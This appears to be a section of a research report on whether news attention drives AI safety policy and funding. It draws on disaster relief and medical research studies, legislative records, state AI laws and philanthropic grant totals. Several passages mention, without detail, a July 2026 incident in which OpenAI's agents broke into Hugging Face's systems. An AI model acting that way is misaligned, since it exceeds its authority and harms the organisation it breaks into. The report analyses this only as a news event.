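Two storms prove nothing, so Eisensee and Strömberg collected 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. The American Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief in 19% of them, and the main television networks covered roughly one in ten on their evening news. Disasters on the news received relief much more often, but they were also worse disasters. The researchers therefore used a method called instrumental variables, which works as follows:

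1. Find something that changes how much coverage a disaster gets but has no connection with how badly the victims need help. They used the dates of the Olympic Games and "news pressure", the number of minutes that broadcasts gave to their top three stories in the 40 days after the disaster.
2. Measure how much it reduces coverage.
3. Measure how much it reduces relief.
4. Divide the fall in relief by the fall in coverage. If other news reduces relief only by keeping disasters off the screen, the result is the effect of coverage.

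| Competing news | Fall in chance of coverage | Fall in chance of relief | Relief divided by coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4 more minutes on the top three stories | 4 points | 3 points | About 0.75 |
| Disaster during an Olympic Games | 5 points | 6 points | About 1.2 |

The second ratio can't be right, because a news story cannot raise the chance of relief by more than 100 percentage points. Both ratios are imprecise and come from rounded figures. When Eisensee and Strömberg used the two kinds of competing news together, they estimated that a story raised the chance of relief by 68 points, with a standard error of 25 points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 points to nearly 100.

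Even this estimate applies only to disasters that television would cover in a quiet news week but not in a busy one. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami was certain to receive aid with or without coverage, and many small floods would have received none even if they had been covered. Averaged over all disasters, coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points.

The method fails if competing news affects relief other than by displacing disaster coverage. Officials might be watching the Olympics, or dealing with a political crisis created by the Games. The researchers dropped the four most political summer Games (1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984), and the effect on relief stayed about the same. They also removed the third of disasters that happened when news pressure was highest, since a national crisis can distract officials as well as journalists. The estimated effect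 of coverage changed little but became much less precise.

This dependence on the news has a large effect on relief. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. The kind of disaster also affects coverage, whatever the time of year. A food shortage would have to kill nearly 39,000 people for every person killed by a volcano to have the same chance of television coverage. Similarly, a chatbot insulting a minister is better suited to television news than a gradual loss of human control over important decisions.

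This is the best evidence in this section that news coverage can change what a government does, but it doesn't cover large programmes or new laws. The relief office already existed and had money to spend, and a single ambassador could declare a disaster and release an initial sum of up to $25,000. The closest equivalents in AI safety are a government testing institute deciding which incident to investigate this month and a foundation with a fund for urgent small grants, both of which can act much faster than Congress.

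Private donors also have different motives from government officials. Eisensee and Strömberg suggest that coverage might influence officials by prompting citizens to lobby, by giving politicians a chance to win good publicity, or by showing officials what the public cares about. All three mechanisms depend on voters, whom a private donor can ignore.

A researcher could try the same method on AI by comparing incidents that became public in busy and quiet news weeks, but there are too few incidents for a precise estimate. The disaster relief estimate had a standard error of 25 points, even with more than 5,000 disasters. With 500 AI incidents, all else equal, the standard error would be about 80 points, which is too large to distinguish a huge effect from no effect.

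### Campaigns for medical research

Medical research is a closer comparison to AI safety than disaster relief is, because its funders choose between problems that may take decades to solve. Rachel Kahn Best's *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012) examines 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. According to Thomas's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded* (2012), diseases with strong advocacy organisations received millions of dollars more in research funding over that period than others did.

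The campaigns also changed the debate over funding, as patients' groups began to compare how much the government spent per death from each disease. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reports Best's finding that the link between deaths and funding at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, grew stronger over time. Lung and liver cancer gained far less than would be expected from their death tolls, apparently because people blame patients for smoking and drinking. If AI campaigners adopted a similar measure, it would favour harms that already have victims, because nobody can calculate dollars per death for a catastrophe that has not happened.

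Best's comparison does not fully separate advocacy from other causes. A promising treatment can attract both researchers and hopeful patients, and a disease with more of both would get more money even if advocacy had no effect.

*Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, by Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat, examines one way lobbying may affect research grants. They studied 955 rare diseases, according to NYU Stern, and found that those with more lobbying got more "soft earmarks", in which Congress encourages the NIH to support research on a disease without ordering it to. But the earmarks were linked only to grants from special programmes for particular diseases, which make up less than a third of the NIH's grants. Lobbying was also more strongly linked to funding where the scientific opportunities were better, so some of it may have given officials useful information.

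*The Birth of the Congressional Clinic* (Godefroy, 2018) has the best claim to show cause. It uses the changes in congressional committee membership that follow elections. For example, a member whose district has unusually many deaths from kidney disease might join the House subcommittee that writes the NIH's budget. This does not change the number of kidney patients in the country or the science, so a shift of money towards kidney research probably comes from the new member. Godefroy found such shifts between 1985 and 2002, and they were larger for clinical than for basic research.

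This applies to AI safety better than the disaster study does, because it concerns a few people with unusual control over a budget. It suggests that who makes the decisions can affect spending even when public attention stays the same. For example, a foundation may double its safety budget in a month with no AI news because its new head of grants has worried about AI for years.

### Money after outbreaks

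Pandemic preparedness, like AI safety, needs most of its money before the disaster. American spending has followed alarm closely. In December 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency funds. When the Zika virus spread in 2016, President Obama asked for $1.9 billion in February. Congress did not approve $1.1 billion until late September, partly because of a dispute over funding for contraception, and officials used leftover Ebola money in the meantime.

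Emergency spending should fall when an emergency ends, so these sums are a poor measure of preparedness. Routine grants are a better one. In 2002, after the 11 September attacks and the anthrax letters, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave states and cities about $940 million to prepare for health emergencies. By 2019, the year before COVID-19 reached the United States, the grants had fallen to about $675 million, roughly half the 2002 amount after inflation, but still far more than before 2001. Funding fell as alarm faded but kept part of its increase, so the case lies between the prediction that funding falls with attention and the prediction that it ratchets up.

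*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a similar course after COVID-19. The pandemic led to an international Pandemic Agreement and stronger health regulations, but political will faded and budgets moved elsewhere before governments made lasting reforms.

None of this isolates the effect of attention. An outbreak brings news coverage, but it also brings sick people and new knowledge about the disease, and any of these could persuade a legislature to spend. The pattern is a reasonable warning about government money for AI safety, which would have to be renewed through the same annual budgets. It is a poorer guide to philanthropy, because donors don't need anyone else's approval.

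### Donors

These studies covered newspaper readers, survey participants, legislators and officials. None followed the people who give large sums to AI safety. Schiff and Schiff could compare thousands of offices, but a handful of donors supply much of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and an experiment on ten people would show very little, even if they agreed to take part.

Accidents of timing may be more useful, as they were in the study of congressional committees. If the head of a foundation's AI programme leaves because of illness and the grants change under her successor, public attention probably isn't the reason. If a court ruling unrelated to AI sharply raises the value of a donor's shares, and his safety grants rise the next year, his increased wealth is a more likely cause than public attention.

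Charities could run an experiment on smaller donors, who are more numerous. When a big AI story breaks, a safety charity could email a random half of its supporters that day and the other half six weeks later. If the first half gave more, the news probably helped. The charity would need to repeat this over several stories, since donors might give more in December than in February. Even then, the result would apply to people who give $50 after reading an email, who may behave differently from a billionaire who has followed AI research for ten years.

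## What legislative records show about attention and AI law

Legislatures publish the dates of their bills, hearings and votes, so researchers can check whether lawmaking speeds up after news coverage increases. But the dates can be misleading, because politicians may have worked on a law for years before the public noticed its subject, and a legislature can hold dozens of hearings without passing anything.

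### What gets Congress talking

Schiff's comparison of tweets and news articles from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT, comes closest to testing whether American politicians follow the public on AI. The table shows how much more Congress tweeted in weeks when public tweets on the same theme rose by one standard deviation. The p-value is the chance of finding a link at least that strong if none existed.

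| Theme | Rise in Congress's tweets | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI in general | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation and the economy | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition between countries | 4% | 0.733 |

The 22% increase amounts to about 1.5 extra tweets a week from all of Congress. A similar rise in *New York Times* coverage was associated with 13% more tweets from Congress, while a rise in Congress's tweets was associated with only 2% more from the public.

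The table is weak evidence that the public had no influence on Congress's attention to ethics, a theme that included safety. Members of Congress sent only about two tweets a week on ethics, so a real effect of 13% could easily miss statistical significance. The trend over the three years is stronger evidence, because ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, but only from 5% or 6% of the public's to 8%. Something other than public tweets must have interested politicians in the subject.

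The "public" in this study was also unusual. It consisted of people who used the hashtag #AI, many of whom probably worked in technology or had something to sell.

### Talk and enactment

The most widely used counts of AI lawmaking come from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* covers state laws, federal regulations and hearings. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* has the latest figures for mentions of AI in legislatures and for AI bills in Congress. The number of state bills comes from *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* and *2025 State of State AI Policy*, both by MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation.

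| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legislative sessions that mentioned AI, 75 countries and territories | 1,557 | 1,889 | No count |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | 171 | 221 | No count |
| Federal regulations on AI | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| AI bills introduced in American states | Under 200 | Over 600 | 1,208 |
| AI laws passed by American states | 49 | 131 | 150 |

The fastest legislative response was in congressional hearings on AI, where the number of witnesses rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023 and was still 102 in 2025. But of the 221 AI bills that members of Congress proposed in 2024, only four passed both chambers.

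The states acted later but passed far more laws. ChatGPT appeared weeks before most state legislatures opened their 2023 sessions, which left little time to draft bills. The number of bills tripled in 2024, when news coverage was levelling off, and doubled in 2025, when coverage fell for part of the year. This fits the theory that friction delays laws more than speeches. It also fits a simpler explanation, that legislators were reacting to the growing use of AI in their states and copying one another's bills.

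National laws show no such delay. Stanford HAI found that new AI laws across 114 countries peaked in 2022, ahead of 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT was released too late in 2022 to have caused that peak. But the count includes any law that contains the words "artificial intelligence", such as a French law that mentions AI as a tool a media regulator may use against online piracy.

Totals for the same states in the same year vary widely depending on what counts as an AI law. For 2025, MultiState counted 144 and Stanford HAI counted 150. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the research group Future of Privacy Forum, looked only at measures likely to affect private AI developers and users, and counted 20 that had passed or become law. Only two states, California and New York, enacted broad safety laws for frontier AI that year.

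More talk about AI does not necessarily mean more support for regulating it either. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments. The share that mentioned AI or related technologies rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. They then used a language model to classify the speeches about AI and work. Of the policy responses in those speeches, 55% were about investing in AI or helping people adopt it, and 22% were about regulating or restricting it. Governing parties favoured adoption more than opposition parties did. Speeches about catastrophic risk might show a different balance, but a rising count of mentions clearly includes many by politicians who want to speed up AI investment and adoption.

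### The wave of 2023

The first big test of whether governments would respond to attention came in 2023.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking developers to pause training of more powerful models for at least six months |
| 16 May | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tells a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models |
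| 30 May | Altman, other company heads and leading researchers sign a one-sentence statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority |
| 7 June | Britain announces an AI safety summit |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety |
| 1 and 2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England |

The open letter's main demand was that developers pause, and none did. The extinction statement did not ask for any particular policy. Yet within eight months of the letter, the American government had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Britain and the United States were also setting up institutes to test models, and 28 countries, including China, had signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

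Governments could do all of this without passing a law. An executive order needs only the president's signature, and a summit declaration is not binding. Congress held many hearings in the same months but enacted no law on frontier safety. The wave is therefore good evidence that governments can act quickly when attention is high, but only through measures that don't require legislation.

It is weaker evidence that attention was the cause. OpenAI released GPT-4 eight days before the letter, and an official might have been alarmed by trying the model rather than by news coverage. Some of the response also relied on earlier work, as Kingdon's theory would predict. The executive order directed the government's standards agency to extend its AI risk guidelines, which it had published in January 2023 because of a 2020 law.

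### What outlasted the wave

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the reporting duty ended with it. Three days later he signed a new order that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries had endorsed.

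The organisations fared better than the rules. Both institutes survived, but dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The summits continued under other names, and an international scientific report on AI safety that began at Bletchley also continued. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks, and California later made such plans compulsory.

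This partly supports Downs's claim that institutions outlast the alarm that created them. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, when news coverage of generative AI was at one of its peaks, so a loss of public interest doesn't explain the revocation. Voters had changed the government, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, and the new president wanted a different policy. Safety rules can be removed, as well as created, during heavy coverage.

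### From proposal to effect

The timing of the main frontier safety measures since 2021 does not match peaks in coverage. If attention produced laws directly, these measures should have passed at or soon after those peaks.

| Measure | Proposed | Outcome | Takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | Parliament passes it in March 2024 | In stages from February 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | February 2024 | Governor vetoes it in September 2024 | Never |
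| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | May 2025 | Senate removes it from a budget bill in July 2025 | Never |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | Governor signs it in September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | Governor signs it in December 2025 | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 2025–26 session | Governor signs it in July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Before Congress | Not a law |

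The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT did not prompt the Act. It did influence the contents, because a bill already moving through a legislature is easy to amend in response to news. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the companies that build them.

California is the best comparison, because the same governor decided on two frontier AI bills by the same state senator a year apart. SB 1047 would have required developers to test their models for safety and let the state's attorney general sue over harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. SB 53 required less of developers than SB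 1047, and an expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto had recommended this kind of transparency in June 2025. Attention can't easily explain the change, since coverage had declined in the middle of 2025 and GPT-5 had just disappointed many users.

Still, without the publicity of 2023, there might have been no SB 1047 to veto and no compromise a year later. If so, the delay between the 2023 letters and a binding American law on frontier safety was almost three years, and a monthly comparison of news and bills cannot detect a delay that long.

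Illinois legislators passed SB 315 before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an article by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. The governor signed the bill in the same month as the break-in, so the signing date misleadingly suggests a quick response. The law follows California's and New York's, and adds compulsory audits by outside firms.

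Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their proposed ban on superintelligence about two months after the break-in, probably as a quick response to that summer's events. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. However, introducing a bill takes only one legislator, and Congress has not passed this one.

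### Laws that shrink before they start

Several of these measures became weaker after the vote but before they were due to take effect. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay became law in the same month that the Hugging Face break-in put AI danger on the front pages. It did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

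Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in May 2024 and then delayed it. In May 2026, before the law had taken effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one about notice and disclosure. Engine attributes this to legal and political pressure, including a lawsuit that the federal Department of Justice joined.

New York also scaled back its law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and the final version allows up to $1 million. The last amendments, which the governor signed in March 2026, limited the main duties to companies with revenue above $500 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026).

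This fits Downs's third stage, when people learn what a solution costs. A company has the most reason to fight a rule just before it has to start paying to comply, and by then few voters are watching. Counts of enacted laws don't show this, because a law that a legislature later guts still counts as one law.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies have become more prominent in Congress as interest in AI has grown. Stanford HAI found that industry's share of witnesses at AI hearings rose from 13% in 2017 and 2018 to 37% in the Congress that began in 2025, while universities' share fell from 26% to 15%. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, but its "other" category, which includes nonprofit organisations, was at 38%. Campaigners' share also rose, and the main declines were among academics and government officials.

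Testifying at a hearing is only a small part of lobbying. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side.

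These sums show that politicians who regulate AI can expect a well-funded opponent, but they don't show how many votes the money has changed. New York's governor signed a weaker version of Bores's bill a month after the fund singled Bores out. Companies sometimes support regulation. Engine reports that OpenAI opposed similar efforts but then endorsed the Illinois law, arguing that a few large states could set a national standard.

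AI safety's low priority among voters helps lobbyists on both sides. Schiff cites older research on complicated subjects that few voters care about, where officials and businesses tend to settle policy with little public involvement. AI safety fits that description well.

### China and pressure on the states

Competition with China gives politicians a reason to resist safety rules even when they accept that AI is dangerous. The argument was spreading in Congress well before ChatGPT. In Schiff's data, the share of Congress's AI tweets about international competition rose from about zero in early 2017 to about a quarter by the end of 2019, with no sign that public tweets had prompted the increase.

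In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Coverage of AI was falling and hardly any voters ranked the subject highly, so public attention to AI is a poor explanation for such a lopsided vote. Governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups had objected to the ban, and senators without strong views on AI could still dislike a measure that took power from their states.

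Supporters of the ban made a second attempt that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. An effort to attach the ban to the annual defence bill also failed. In December 2025 Trump, acting without Congress, ordered the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to consider withholding broadband money from states with rules the administration found too burdensome.

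The order's effect is hard to see in the total number of state AI laws. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new laws by 1 July 2026, against 121 by the same date a year earlier. Only 29 states had passed one, down from 39. Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states acting, but much of the drop is probably because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Stanford HAI's two reports imply that these four states passed 31 AI laws in 2025, far more than the fall of 12 in Brennen's count. The two sources count laws differently, but the number of new AI laws probably rose among states that met in both years.

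Brennen also checked whether states with more broadband money at stake had held back from passing AI laws. States that had passed no AI law had received $921 million on average, compared with $742 million for states that had passed one. This apparent caution depends on California, which was still in session and which Brennen expected to pass a law. Counting California as having passed one reverses the pattern, with averages of $780 million for states without a law and $874 million for states with one.

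In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft came out a month before the break-in, so federal politicians were already negotiating over frontier audits when the summer's alarm began.

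### Data centres and children

State legislators have been most active where they can identify a particular victim or building. In 2025 California and New York were the only states to pass laws on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Brennen found that another 14 states had passed similar laws by July 2026, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. These laws typically require a chatbot's operator to warn users that it is not human and to deal with talk of self-harm. In Congress, a bill to keep under-18s away from AI companions passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April 2026, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).

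Data centres have also drawn attention from both parties. States passed 28 laws on data centres in the first half of 2026. Until recently such laws mostly offered tax breaks, but many of the new ones protect households from higher electricity bills or give officials more control over construction. Oklahoma now requires power companies to charge data centres for the costs they create, and Idaho has limited where data centres can buy water for cooling. Dozens of cities have paused construction. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause, but the governor vetoed it.

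Frontier safety legislation advanced much more slowly. Illinois was the only state to pass a full frontier law in the first half of 2026, and Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections found in such laws.

This contrast could mean that child safety and data centres are displacing catastrophic risk on legislators' agendas. Legislators have limited time, and one who has voted for a chatbot law can tell voters she has dealt with AI. Trump's December order gives them another reason to favour child safety and data centres, because it exempts state laws on both from federal challenge but leaves frontier AI laws exposed. Brennen thinks the exemptions may have steered states towards those subjects, though he expects both would have drawn plenty of attention anyway.

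The records of individual states, however, suggest that local concerns do not use up a legislature's willingness to regulate AI. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the state's frontier law, SB 53, and a law on companion chatbots within a fortnight of each other, and New York passed both kinds of law that year. Child-safety groups also helped to defeat a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which could have blocked SB 53. Newsom signed the bill less than three months after the ban's defeat. But three states with frontier laws are too few to settle the matter, and all three are run by Democrats, who may simply favour more regulation of every kind.

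Laws that share the "AI" label can address different problems. A rule that a chatbot must say it isn't human would not stop an AI agent from breaking into a company's computers, and a pause on data centres in Maine may only send the builders to another state. The laws are more likely to be connected through the people who work on them. Sanders, who introduced the superintelligence ban, had earlier proposed a national pause on new data centres with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. California legislators have also considered requiring companies to assess the risks of children's companion chatbots before releasing them, the kind of check that safety campaigners want for frontier models.

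## What philanthropic grant records show

Private donors could respond to news much faster than lawmakers do, and records of AI safety grants go back far enough to check whether they have. But nobody has counted the grants the same way over the whole period, so the longest available series combines several estimates with different scopes.

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | About $9 million | The Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate of all spending on AI safety |
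| 2019 | About $40 million | An estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours of spending by donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good |
| 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of spending to reduce risks from AI |
| 2023 | About $80 million | Grants from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund |
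| 2024 | About $215 million | The same three funders, but with a broader count for Open Philanthropy |
| 2025 | About $390 million | As for 2024 |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | As for 2024, including what the largest funder expects to commit by the end of the year |

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has provided most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The Long-Term Future Fund made smaller grants, often to individuals.

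Only the last three rows are close to comparable. They imply growth of about 80% in 2025 and at least 170% in 2026. The apparent jump in 2024 may be largely due to a change in how grants were counted. The 2023 figure for Open Philanthropy comes from an outside tally of its grants for research on severe risks, while the later figures are its own totals, which also include security work and programmes that bring new people into the field.

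The next table lists the main funders alongside the news. Coefficient Giving's figures from 2024 onwards come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Most of the other figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide by Manifund, a platform through which donors fund individual projects.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News about AI | Steep rise | Levels off | Peak in January, then a decline | Renewed rise |
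| Coefficient Giving | About $46 million | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| SFF | $33 million | $41 million | $35 million | $64 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | No figure | Under $30 million | Over $60 million | About $200 million expected |
| OpenAI Foundation | No grants | No grants | No grants | About $250 million expected |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5 million to $7 million | $5 million to $6 million | $1.2 million | Closed in August |

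Coefficient's giving grew by 109% in 2025, and Longview, which advises wealthy donors, also more than doubled the money it directed to AI. In the same year, SFF's total fell by 15% and the Long-Term Future Fund's by more than three-quarters. All four had access to the same news, so attention alone can't explain these differences.

The two largest new entries for 2026 are uncertain. Longview's $200 million was a target on a web page that Longview has since removed. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November. Its programme also covers biological threats, cyber-attacks and AI's effects on young people, so not all of its $250 million would count as safety funding under a narrow definition.

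The Long-Term Future Fund still had about $3.7 million to pass on when it closed, and its outgoing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. The closure therefore does not show that donors had lost interest.

### Three totals for one funder

Sources put Coefficient's AI giving in 2025 at $324.3 million, $351 million or $409 million. The lowest figure is the sum of the 189 grants listed under its main AI fund in its public database. Manifund reached $409 million by adding 43 grants, worth $85 million, from a Coefficient fund for global catastrophic risks in general, so its total is probably too high for AI alone.

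The $351 million is Coefficient's own count of its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. It can exceed the database total because the database is incomplete. On 1 November 2026, for example, Manifund could not find a $160 million grant in the database that Coefficient had announced in July. Entries also change after publication. In the second half of September, the 2025 total for the catastrophic risks fund fell from $97 million to about $85 million, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants.

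The $351 million figure is the best one for calculating growth, because Coefficient gives a 2024 total with the same stated scope. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that grants for technical research more than tripled, from $46 million to $157 million. If the categories match, all other grants grew by about 59%, from $122 million to $194 million.

### Why money did not surge in 2023

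Safety funding grew far less than news coverage did in 2023, and Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, may have given less than at its earlier peak. Its grants for technical safety reached $81.7 million in 2021, while the outside tally puts its AI safety grants of every kind at about $46 million in 2023.

One reason is the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its founders launched a charitable fund, the FTX Future Fund, in February 2022. By August it had given AI safety an estimated $32 million, though named grants total only $18.7 million. At the higher estimate, the fund would have given about $64 million in a full year, more than Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023. The field lost one of its biggest donors when FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT and attention started to rise. Some charities had to return money they had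 already received.

Moskovitz's fortune also shrank in 2022, when shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost almost two-thirds of their value. The shares nearly tripled during 2023, but a foundation that set its budget at the start of that year would have done so when they were near their low point. They recovered in time for the larger budgets of 2024 and 2025.

Publicity can make a donor willing to give, but it can't quickly produce experienced research teams to fund. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in his letter that a lack of talent and strategic clarity held back its early AI grants, and that its technical safety team had a slow start in 2024.

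The main donors decided to fund AI safety without being persuaded by news coverage. Open Philanthropy began funding it in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. The largest single gift on record came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. The tables leave this gift out because the institute kept most of the money to spend over many years. Including it would make 2021 the biggest year before 2026, because of a boom in cryptocurrency.

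Attention may have had more effect on new funders. Of the 13 funders in Manifund's guide, three began in 2023: Manifund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the foundation behind the German GTR AI Safety Fund. Manifund expects the three to give about $58 million together in 2026, about 3% of the total for all 13. Their founders may have been reacting to the news, to GPT-4 itself or to the funding gap left by FTX.

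### Governance grants and staff

Grants for AI governance, meaning research and advocacy on laws and institutions, match the record of public attention more closely. By one estimate, they grew from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, though much of that growth came before ChatGPT was released.

| Year | Governance grants | Change from the previous year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | $0.4 million | No figure |
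| 2020 | $1.5 million | No figure |
| 2021 | $3.6 million | +140% |
| 2022 | $10.3 million | +186% |
| 2023 | $18.4 million | +79% |

The percentage increase was larger in 2022 than in 2023, although 2023 added slightly more dollars. The low starting point also exaggerates the rise. The series seems to leave out a five-year, $55 million grant that Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University in 2019 to found a research centre on security and technology. That grant was three times the 2023 total. Spread evenly, it would come to $11 million a year, more than the table's total for governance grants in any year before 2023.

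Staff numbers show a similar difference between policy and technical work. One researcher estimates that between 2022 and 2025, the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety grew from about 300 to 600, while the number working full-time on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work grew from about 100 to 500. Technical hiring began to climb around 2020, but non-technical hiring sped up around 2023, when governments were holding their first summits and hearings on the subject.

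These counts are rough, as they mostly cover people at organisations known for AI safety and miss many academics who do similar work without calling it AI safety. Some of the non-technical growth was also in public bodies, including about 50 people at the European Union's AI Office. Still, if attention affected the field in 2023, it probably affected policy work more than laboratory research, because a parliament's sudden interest creates demand for policy advice.

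Funding has since grown faster than staff. The total workforce grew by about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025, while Coefficient Giving's grantmaking more than doubled in 2025 alone. The extra money can go to higher salaries, more computing power and longer grants. Coefficient says the main limit on its impact is staff time. According to Manifund, 43 Coefficient employees work on AI-focused teams, so if Coefficient gave $1 billion in a year, each would have to assess and award about $23 million on average.

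### Why giving doubled in 2025

The largest funder doubled its AI giving in the same year as GPT-5's disappointing launch. This is some evidence against the prediction that funding falls when enthusiasm does, but it is weaker because the funder decided to expand before the disappointment.

Coefficient Giving says its technical team noticed early in 2025 that better models had made safety experiments more useful. For example, a researcher studying whether models will deceive their users learns more from a model capable of deception. The team concluded that the field now lacked money and people more than ideas. It published a detailed call for proposals, simplified its approvals and made more than 200 grants over the year. GPT-5 came out in August, and by then many of those applications would already have been under way.

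Coefficient's giving to all causes grew by a little over 50% in 2025. If AI had kept the same share of the budget, AI grants would have risen from $168 million to about $252 million. They reached $351 million, so budget growth explains a little under half of the increase and a shift towards AI explains the rest. Concern about AI, whatever its source, could explain the shift but is a poor explanation for the overall growth.

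Multi-year grants exaggerate the yearly changes in funding. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $43.2 million to technical safety, nearly five times the Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate of spending across the whole field. But $30 million of that was a three-year grant to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. The effect is larger in 2026. Coefficient's staff have recommended over $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI. Those two grants add about $138 million to the 2026 total but pay for only about $58 million of work a year.

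### Coefficient's stated reasons

Coefficient committed $352 million to AI in August 2026, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. This was the month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Since May, two months before the break-in, Coefficient's staff had expected to give about $1 billion to AI in 2026. The break-in therefore can't explain the size of the annual budget, though it may have changed the timing or choice of some grants.

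In September the head of Coefficient's AI and biosecurity grants gave two main reasons for the expansion:

1. Many experts now expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, to arrive sooner. She or he had also changed position, mainly because of faster progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents, "unprecedented revenue growth at frontier AI companies" and personal experience of using AI.
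2. Coefficient expects new donors to enter the field. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today can prepare them to use much larger sums in two years.

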